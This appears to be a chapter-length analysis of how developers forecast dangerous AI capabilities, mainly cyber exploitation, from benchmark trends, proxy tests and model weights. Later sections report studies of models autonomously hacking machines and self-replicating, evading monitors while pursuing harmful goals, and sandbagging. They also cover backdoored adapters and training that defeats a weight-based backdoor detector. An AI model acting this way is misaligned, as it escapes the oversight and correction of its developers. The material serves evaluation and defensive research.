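Outsiders often don't know how much compute a company used to train a model, but they do know when the company released it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods, three that start from training compute and three that start from the release date. Some predict a benchmark score directly. Others first predict a general measure of ability and then use an S-curve to convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

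They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical errors for the best models of each period, as fractions of the full score, were as follows.

| Starting from | Direct forecast | By way of Elo | By way of PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The best method used the release date and was off by about 8 percentage points. It may have done best because the date reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute. However, some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

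In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best systems would score 66% on Cybench in January 2026 and reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" Cybench. Anthropic released the model to selected organisations on April 7, 2026. If saturation means a score of at least 90%, the result came about eight months before Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast and at the start of their forecast interval. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out gains from letting models reason for longer.

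### The Mythos deviation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied how unusual Mythos Preview was. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into a single index. The index adapts a method like the educational-testing formula. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit the known scores. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

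Epoch first had to adjust some of the scores. ExploitGym, for example, asks models to exploit 898 real flaws to run code of their choice on the target. Its designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum score. Without this correction, a model near the real limit would seem to have plenty of room to improve.

Since early 2025, the best models' scores on the index had followed a straight line. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), with the score expected of a model released in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

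Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch gives two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic made available in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap, so a forecaster relying on the older ones would have missed the jump even after it had happened.

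The index covers writing exploits much better than finding flaws, for which Epoch could find no unsaturated public benchmark based on source code. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the increase may not reflect a leap in the ability to find flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Mythos Preview might therefore have been far ahead of trend at writing exploits but close to it at finding flaws.

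### The UK institute's time horizons

To measure progress, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long each of its cyber tasks would take an expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. If the horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

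2^(t/T).

A 16-minute time horizon grows to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and to 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in May 2026 that it couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate had seemed solid because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and figures from METR, a research organisation that measures horizons on software tasks, implied 4.2 months. But leaving out a model only tests whether the estimate depends too much on that model, so it can't show whether the next one will follow the trend. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction.

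AISI was also running out of tasks long enough to test the models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, so nobody can tell from the results whether its time horizon was fifteen hours or fifty. The expert times for these long tasks are uncertain too, because AISI has timed few people on them.

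AISI has since built harder tests, in which a model must take over a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

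Wei and colleagues described this kind of jump, and the choice of score probably accounts for part of it. A network attack is a chain of steps, so a small improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a smaller change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios that Epoch includes in its index, rose from 27% to 59%. That is a large improvement, but a forecaster could at least have fitted a curve to the earlier score.

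Scoring partial progress can also give warning while complete attacks still fail. On one of its earlier simulated networks, AISI counts how many of 32 steps a model completes. ExploitBench, one of the newer benchmarks in Epoch's index, gives credit for each of 16 abilities that an attacker gains on the way to running code of their choice. If a model's average rises from 6 abilities to 11, its developer has reason to worry even if no exploit has fully worked.

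### How much margin to leave

Suppose the trend puts a dangerous level of exploit-writing 12 months away and the developer needs 6 months to build safeguards. If the trend were exact, the developer could wait 6 months before starting. But if the next model is as far ahead of trend as Mythos Preview was, the capability will arrive in 5 months, before the work has begun. If the model is 13 months ahead, the top of Epoch's interval, the capability has already arrived.

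Mythos Preview is an unusual case, and people noticed this before Epoch measured how unusual it was. The 3 months for GPT-5.5 may be closer to an ordinary error. AISI's results don't independently confirm Epoch's, because Epoch's index includes AISI's tests. Still, a safety margin is meant to cover unusual cases, and two of the leading developers beat the trend in the same month, so a margin that covers only ordinary errors seems too small. With a larger margin, developers will sometimes build safeguards months before they need them.

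Seven months is also a long time compared with how quickly capabilities spread. AISI found in July 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. A government that planned its defences around the trend could therefore lose all the time it expected to have between the first model with a capability and the first downloadable model with it.

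### Somebody has to elicit the earlier models

Almost every point on Epoch's graph comes from having a model write exploits or carry out simulated attacks. Forecasting a dangerous capability from such scores therefore avoids elicitation only for the newest model. This is still useful, because a weak model that exploits a few well-known flaws is safer to test than a strong one that might find new flaws. But a developer that refused to elicit dangerous capabilities from any of its models would have no trend to extrapolate.

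The forecast also depends on how well the earlier models were elicited. In the worked example, scores of 5% and 20% led to a forecast of 54%. If better tools had doubled both scores, to 10% and 40%, the same arithmetic would have given 80%. Real differences can be nearly this large. On a benchmark of software repairs, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, while the best public system using that model scored 62%. They forecast that models would reach 90% in January 2028 with simple tools and in March 2026 with the best ones.

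Weak elicitation distorts a forecast less if it is equally weak for every model, because the trend may then have roughly the right slope even if it is too low. This is one reason AISI uses the same 2.5-million-token limit for every model. But newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the same limit underestimates their capabilities by more. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

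Refusals can distort a trend too. If each generation refuses more requests for exploits than the last, scores may level off while the models' ability keeps rising. AISI's testers avoided this on their hardest network by using versions of the models without cyber safeguards, but most outsiders can't get those versions. A model that deliberately did badly would distort the trend in the same way, and removing the safeguards wouldn't help.

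## Can harmless tests stand in for dangerous ones?

A developer can use harmless proxy tasks instead of having its models, even older ones, write exploits. These proxies could be general-ability benchmarks, questions about knowledge close to the hazard, or harmless components of a dangerous process. Each type of proxy requires its own assumption about how the score relates to the danger.

### General ability as an early warning

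Writing an exploit takes reasoning, planning and programming, so a model that is bad at all three is unlikely to write a good one. If other dangerous capabilities also depend on broad ability, ordinary benchmarks can show which models need a closer look. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies this idea to six abilities it names as precursors of dangerous capabilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy (including planning and tool use), and advanced software engineering. Microsoft calls scores on these abilities leading indicators.

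The company screens a model during and after its initial training, after any later training and before release, then at least every six months. Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, in which evaluators elicit the dangerous capability itself. The framework doesn't specify what score counts as frontier.

Microsoft uses three criteria to choose benchmarks. The best models must typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes can't distinguish between them. The benchmark must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, instead of an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough prompts to allow for randomness in the model's answers. If a model's true success rate is 60%, its score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on 100 questions and about 1.5 on 1,000.

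Screening of this kind is common. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that developers typically set two thresholds in sequence, starting with one for an "enabling capability". It also describes relative assessments, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, than a model it has already judged safe to release.

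These methods fail when a model's general abilities don't predict its dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept their general ability but scored at chance on dual-use biology, so a general benchmark would have overestimated the danger and led the developer to run an unnecessary test. Underestimating the danger is worse, and specialised training could cause that. Microsoft repeats its screen after fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's compute. For the 400-billion-parameter example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train on 5 trillion tokens. A developer could teach a model a great deal about exploits with a thousandth of that. The six-monthly check might come too late, and a maths benchmark might not detect the new skill anyway.

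Microsoft regards general benchmarks as the most useful leading indicator for now. It plans to shift its screening towards more direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

### Questions that stop short of the hazard

A developer can test more directly by asking a model about subjects close to the dangerous one. The assumption is that anyone who knows how to build a weapon also knows certain less dangerous facts, so a model that can't answer questions about those facts probably can't help build the weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the best-known set of such questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). At its release, it had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and had cost more than $200,000 to develop.

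Attackers could use a public test of real weapons knowledge as a manual. Li and colleagues therefore divided knowledge into three levels. In biology, the lowest level holds textbook facts about cells, and the highest would hold instructions for making smallpox. Their test, WMDP, draws on the middle level, which includes methods for reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequences. Its questions cover information that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the most hazardous information. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a question can cover one of these without explaining how to combine them. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

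The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to what the attacker does after breaking in. Some ask the model to reason about source code or the contents of network packets, and a few involve very simple exploits. If the developer's model in the running example fails these questions, it probably lacks some of the knowledge needed to write exploits. Even if it passes, it may be unable to find a flaw in a large program and work through the failed attempts that lead to a working exploit. Li and colleagues also distinguish between having this knowledge and being able to use it in an attack.

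A low score can also mislead. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly to measure unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, and their unlearning method greatly reduced models' scores. But O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning can quickly restore suppressed knowledge. Once a developer has used the benchmark as a target for unlearning, a low score is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. A high score may not reflect knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues could often answer WMDP's biology questions just by choosing the longest option.

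### Hazardous knowledge or just a bigger model?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of maths, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then combined each model's scores into a single number, using the technique behind Pimpale and colleagues' PC-1. This number accounted for 71% of the variation in scores across 26 chat models. They used it as a general capability score and measured how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking from each safety benchmark.

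The published correlations for WMDP are negative because the team counted lower accuracy as safer. The signs are reversed below so that the correlations apply to accuracy.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemical security | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same thing.

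These results support Microsoft's approach, since the 2024 models' general ability was quite a good guide to how they ranked on hazardous knowledge. They also suggest that a developer could have learned little more from WMDP than from the compute total. But the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time, and almost any test of knowledge would put such different models in roughly the same order. Correlations could be much lower among today's leading models, which are much closer in ability. A WMDP score is also only a proxy, so the table doesn't show how well general ability predicts success at building a weapon.

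The underlying problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflect model size. If maths scores and exploit-writing each have a correlation of 0.9 with size and are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. A developer could then mistake maths for an excellent proxy for exploit-writing, even though it would have no predictive value among models of the same size.

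Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI system's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with some random error in the scores. The model fit results from a public leaderboard better than the standard method from psychology, which ignores size, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws. The data came from general reasoning tasks, so the thesis doesn't establish which benchmarks are valid proxies for dangerous capabilities. A developer could still use the method to check whether a high score on security questions reflects anything beyond the system's size.

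Even among models of the same size, a single score can reflect several abilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds this problem in capability evaluations generally. A model might answer a multiple-choice question about buffer overflows by remembering a textbook, ruling out implausible answers or working out what the code does. Only the last ability is much use for exploiting a program nobody has written about.

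### Adding up the steps

Evaluators can instead divide a dangerous process into steps and test a harmless version of each. This works only if success on the separate steps determines success on the whole process, and that relationship is more complicated than it seems.

Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps, and that a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one chance at each, it completes the whole attack with probability

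0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

If an AI system has a 0.9 chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, and attempts are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. If the system can retry each step once, the success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90. The same test scores are therefore consistent with an attack that usually fails and one that usually succeeds.

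The answer changes again if failures are correlated. If one network in ten has a defence that stops the model at every step, and the model always succeeds on the others, it will still score 90% on each step. But it will complete 90% of attacks without any retries, and retries won't help with the rest. At the other extreme, if every attempt fails at exactly one of the ten steps, with the failures spread evenly across them, each step will still have a 90% success rate but no attack will succeed. Without knowing how failures are correlated, the evaluator can say only that the overall success rate is between 0% and 90%.

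In practice, repeated attempts at the same task tend to fail together. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from mistakes, includes 144 cases in which researchers ran the same continuation of a task twice. The first run failed in 53 cases, and the second succeeded in only four of those (about 8%), compared with 62% of all cases. This is probably because some cases were much harder than others. The second run was a plain repeat that didn't draw on the first, so an attacker who learns from an error message might do better.

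How much a retry helps also depends on what the model loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a test that Google DeepMind gave to early Gemini models as part of its work on self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to spread and sustain itself. In one four-step task, the evaluators started the model ten times from a prepared position at each step, and all 40 runs failed.

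After 40 failures in a row, evaluators can't rule out, at 97.5% confidence, that the model has an 8.8% chance of success at every step, because a model with that chance would fail 40 times in a row about one time in 40. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many more attempts at individual steps the model could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row and could make at least 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total and could make just 10 attempts. A hacker who has stolen a password usually keeps it when the next step fails, so the smaller number may often be the relevant one.

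Both numbers depend on three assumptions that the test doesn't check: that the model does no better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, that failures have no hidden common cause, and that the model can't reach the goal by another route.

### The case of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench suite tests separate skills that an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, but it doesn't claim that passing them all guarantees that a model can.

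*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports success rates along a complete chain, in which a model breaks into a machine, obtains a model's weights and gets a copy running. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 started the task in 37 of 43 runs and took full control of the target machine in all 37. It obtained the weights in 32 runs and started the software for running the copy in 26, but the copy responded in only 6. The success rate among runs that reached each step averaged 86% over the nine recorded steps, but only 14% of the 43 runs completed the whole chain.

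Multiplying these nine rates gives the exact overall success rate, because each describes runs that had already passed the earlier steps. Separate component tests don't have this advantage, because they start the model from positions that the evaluators prepared, which may be tidier than the ones it would create itself.

The results also show that a reassuring figure can quickly go out of date. If Opus 4.5 had never failed at the last step, it would have completed the chain in 60% of runs. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, completed it in 81%. The hardest step can also change between models. The older Claude Opus 4 mostly failed earlier, when it tried to obtain the weights. An evaluator who averaged the steps, or watched only the one that was hardest for Opus 4, would have missed that the last step was what most limited Opus 4.5.

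Refusals also lowered some of the totals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found the files it needed to copy in 41% of all runs, but in 94% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

The recorded steps don't include earning money for computing power or evading detection, which lasting replication outside a laboratory might require. A review of earlier evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates a 2025 study of component tasks as weak evidence against autonomous replication and a study with fewer but more integrated scenarios as weak evidence for it. The review describes a substantial gap between doing the parts and replicating under realistic constraints.

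Component scores can still predict behaviour in more complicated tests. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 29 tasks to score 13 models on harmful motives, harmful capabilities and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a model needed some of each for a high product. They also ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal while another model checked its actions. Across the 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with how often they achieved the harmful goal undetected.

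With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models came from one family. Predictions for particular models in particular scenarios were weaker, with a correlation of 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but different failure rates. Capability tests alone would have missed that difference, which seems to have come mainly from how well the two models evaded monitoring.

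### Predicting how much a model helps people

For biological weapons, developers often care less about what a model can do alone than about uplift, the improvement in what people can do with its help. Measuring uplift takes trials with human participants, which can last months. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting it from benchmark scores. They define uplift as the ratio

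U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

and would estimate it for a new model with a formula of the form

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ.

Each BM is the model's score on a benchmark, and the β values come from fitting the formula to past trials. The formula for biological weapons might use biology exams, and the one for cyberattacks might use programming and exploit-writing tests. Developers would run human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crossed a set threshold.

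The proposal is sensible, but nobody has enough data to fit the formula well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks, and only five give a value for U. Those values are noisy. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied people's scores for planning how to acquire bioweapons by 2.1. In another trial of the same model on the same kind of task, the multiplier was 1.5 and not statistically significant. A formula based on the model's benchmark scores would have to predict the same value for both trials.

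In the most worrying case, people can't do the task at all without the model, so the ratio's denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but a regression can't fit an infinite value.

Past trials also used harmless stand-ins, or proxies, for the most dangerous tasks, so the proxies need checking as well. The paper suggests describing each task with 18 numbers, for features such as the expertise and materials it requires, and using the similarity between two tasks to predict whether one is a valid proxy for the other. In its worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

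The constants in this example are only illustrative. With the same constants, two tasks with no similarity would still have a 68% chance of being valid proxies for each other. The paper also suggests a low standard for validity, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. Finding real values for the constants would require measuring uplift on the target tasks, including some too dangerous for an ordinary trial.

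### When a cheap test is enough

Proxy tests are cheap, safe and easy to repeat. A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers, nobody has to keep a working exploit secure afterwards, and outsiders can check a developer's result by running the same public questions. A developer can also test every saved copy of a model during training. A proxy used as a screen can be imprecise as long as it flags every dangerous model, because a false alarm leads to a deeper assessment that the developer would have had to carry out anyway without the screen.

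This is a good argument for screening the many small and fast models that companies such as Microsoft build, but a much weaker one for screening the most advanced models. A test of basic security knowledge will flag every model that can already take over AISI's hardest simulated network, so the developer won't learn which of them is more dangerous. Switching to a harder benchmark makes it possible to tell new models apart again, but their scores can't be compared with those of old models unless the developer retests the old ones or links the benchmarks statistically, as Epoch does in its cyber index.

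Uneven abilities are harder to deal with. Claude Mythos Preview may have been further ahead at writing exploits than at finding flaws, and those two skills are much more alike than either is to competition maths. A developer can lower the threshold on a general benchmark to catch specialised models, but one low enough to catch a small model trained mainly on exploits would probably also send most ordinary programming models for deeper assessment.

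## What can be read from a model's weights without running it?

Proxy tests measure how a model behaves on something other than the dangerous task. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a model's weights determine its behaviour on every possible input. Whatever makes one model able to write exploits and another unable must therefore be somewhere in the weights, but it is hard to find.

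### Why the file doesn't read like a program

A weight file consists of large tables of numbers, with labels that show where each table belongs in the architecture. Nobody chose the numbers, and the file contains no explanation of what they do. This makes it harder to read than an unfamiliar program, which a programmer can usually follow because whoever wrote it named its parts and gave most of them one job.

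Many different files also describe the same network. The units within a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 10^178 equivalent orderings. A method that compared two of these files number by number would treat them as different networks.

People can rarely describe what an individual weight does. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a language model writes a short description of when a given weight matters, and an automated check tests the description on new data. This succeeded for 5% to 9% of the nonzero weights in two ordinary language models, and for 17% to 35% in two models designed so that most of their weights are zero. The check also requires running the network.

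### Statistics that track quality

It is still possible to measure a weight matrix without understanding it. Before training, a matrix W typically contains random numbers. Training adds structure, which shows up in the eigenvalues of WᵀW. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In trained networks, the number of large eigenvalues often falls off roughly as a power law,

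ρ(u) ∝ u^(−α),

where ρ(u) is the density of eigenvalues of size u. A small α means a heavy tail, with a few directions much stronger than the rest. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, used such measures to predict how good published networks were without any training or test data. The predictions worked well for image models, but only for comparisons within a group of models.

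Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, offer a statistical explanation and a measure that needs only the last layer. With its one adjustable setting at the best value, the measure is

F = constant + ½ log(A/G),

where A is the ordinary average of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean. Lower values should mean a better model. F tracked test accuracy among image classifiers, the Pythia language models and the Qwen3.5 models. The derivation assumes that a network fits its training examples exactly, which large language models often don't, so for them the support is the observed correlation.

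The developer in the running example would gain little from this. It already knows its model's loss, and a measure of overall quality can't distinguish a model that is good at exploits from one that is good at summaries. Someone who has downloaded an undocumented model might find it more useful.

### Learning from many trained networks

Researchers can train a predictor on the weights of many networks whose properties they know, instead of choosing a statistic in advance. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner et al., 2020) did this with small image classifiers. Its predictor needed only a few statistics of the weights to account for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy, and it could also rank much larger networks fairly well.

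Later methods compress a whole weight file into a short code, from which a predictor can estimate the model's accuracy, training stage and training settings. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) extends the idea to predicting the final accuracy of a network still in training.

Applying this to exploit-writing would take a large collection of models with known exploit-writing ability, which someone would first have to elicit from each model. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of leading models for this purpose, so much of the recent work studies small additions to existing models.

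The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, which stores a change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter needs 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for a full change. People share adapters freely online, and some might contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger.

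Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of four types of attention matrix and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers per adapter. The classifier made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of backdoored adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only within one group of test adapters. Its method used little more than the size of the adapters' changes to the weights.

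These scores probably overstate how well the approach would work elsewhere. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites work in which the AUC of such detection fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The thresholds didn't carry over between models.

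A detector may not need dangerous training examples. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) addresses adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. It trains its detectors only on harmless adapters with known subjects, varying lawful features such as age and visual domain. Researchers could similarly train a detector on adapters for harmless security topics. It might reveal that an adapter was trained on exploits, but such training doesn't necessarily make a model good at them.

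### Subtracting the earlier version

When the earlier version of a model is available, an analyst can subtract its weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_new − W_old.

The result contains everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. Singular value decomposition then splits it into separate directions, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which the change pushes the model's activations, each v is the input pattern that triggers the push, and each σ is the strength of that push.

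Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They ran the models and flagged any text whose activations lined up unusually well or unusually badly with one of these directions. In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, this method caught between 93% and 100% of the completions with the trigger present, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it caught 67%, perhaps because the trigger words were common in the text used to define normal behaviour.

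Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to find out what developers had emphasised in fine-tuning three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran a million conversations through each model and had another model describe those whose activations were at the extremes of each direction. They found that Qwen 2.5 tended to use emojis, which a separate test confirmed. The method isn't purely static, because interpreting the directions found in the weights requires activations from running the model. An audit using it can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

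Two other methods that start from weight changes also run the model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes. This can isolate an implanted behaviour while discarding the training that taught the model to deny it, but the reduced model must then be run to see the behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) adds an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. *LoRAcles*, by contrast, feeds an adapter's weights to a second language model trained to answer questions about them, so the suspect model doesn't have to run. It has the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of models with implanted hidden behaviours.

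Khilar's method never runs the suspect model either. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, since even two harmless fine-tunes of the same model produce rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its scores in a handful of harmless fine-tunes:

z = (s − average) / standard deviation.

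For one backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest z of 49,152 tokens. The token with the highest z was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with about 360 million parameters.

Khilar then defeated the method in all eight models tested by training each one to keep this statistic low while it learned the backdoor. The backdoors still worked every time. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left a backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it.

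### Asking a language model to read the numbers

In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. The model named the games that four of them played and the shapes that three others drew. The result suggests a convenient way to audit networks, but a model could guess such answers correctly from a network's size.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls. Claude recognised all 10 untrained networks. In small language models, it found the component that copies repeated text in all 15 attempts. But when asked what language those models had learned from, it always answered "English", although in a third of the attempts the model had learned from Python code and in another third from Japanese in Roman letters.

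Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same weakness when Claude examined image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude mistook a satellite-image network with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, Claude still worked out which outputs belonged together, but every pair of class names it gave was wrong. When he scrambled the numbers within each table, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

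One of Kundu's tests involved a tendency that evaluators might care about, agreeing with whatever the user suggests. He trained three pairs of models with 270 million parameters each, one in each pair to do this and the other to answer correctly. Claude picked the agreeable model in all six attempts without running either. GPT-6 Astra had failed a similar test, but Claude also had the vocabulary and the table that links tokens to internal values. The two attempts on each pair weren't independent, and guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

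Claude and GPT-6 Astra are general-purpose models with no special training in reading weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about networks of about 2,000 parameters. Its training included various harmless defects but no backdoors. It then detected one type of backdoor with an AUC of 0.93 and a mixture of four types, some designed to evade detection, with an AUC of 0.81.

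At the setting that caught 94% of the first type, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had such a backdoor, only about one flag in 22 would be correct. Nobody yet knows whether the approach can work on networks millions of times larger.

### Working back to the training data

Claude's guesses about training data were poor, but a method that uses a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can do better. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search a large public collection for documents whose gradients, the weight changes that training on them would cause, best match the actual change.

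On a news-classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on randomly selected documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. Computing gradients requires running the model on the candidate documents, so this method isn't purely static either. It can find useful substitutes for the training data even when the collection contains none of the real data. If the selected documents were mostly exploit write-ups, an auditor would have good reason to question the developer, but couldn't conclude that the model had trained on those documents.

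### What theory rules out

Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every possible program. People sometimes cite it as proof of a stronger claim, that nobody can determine what a network will do by inspecting it.

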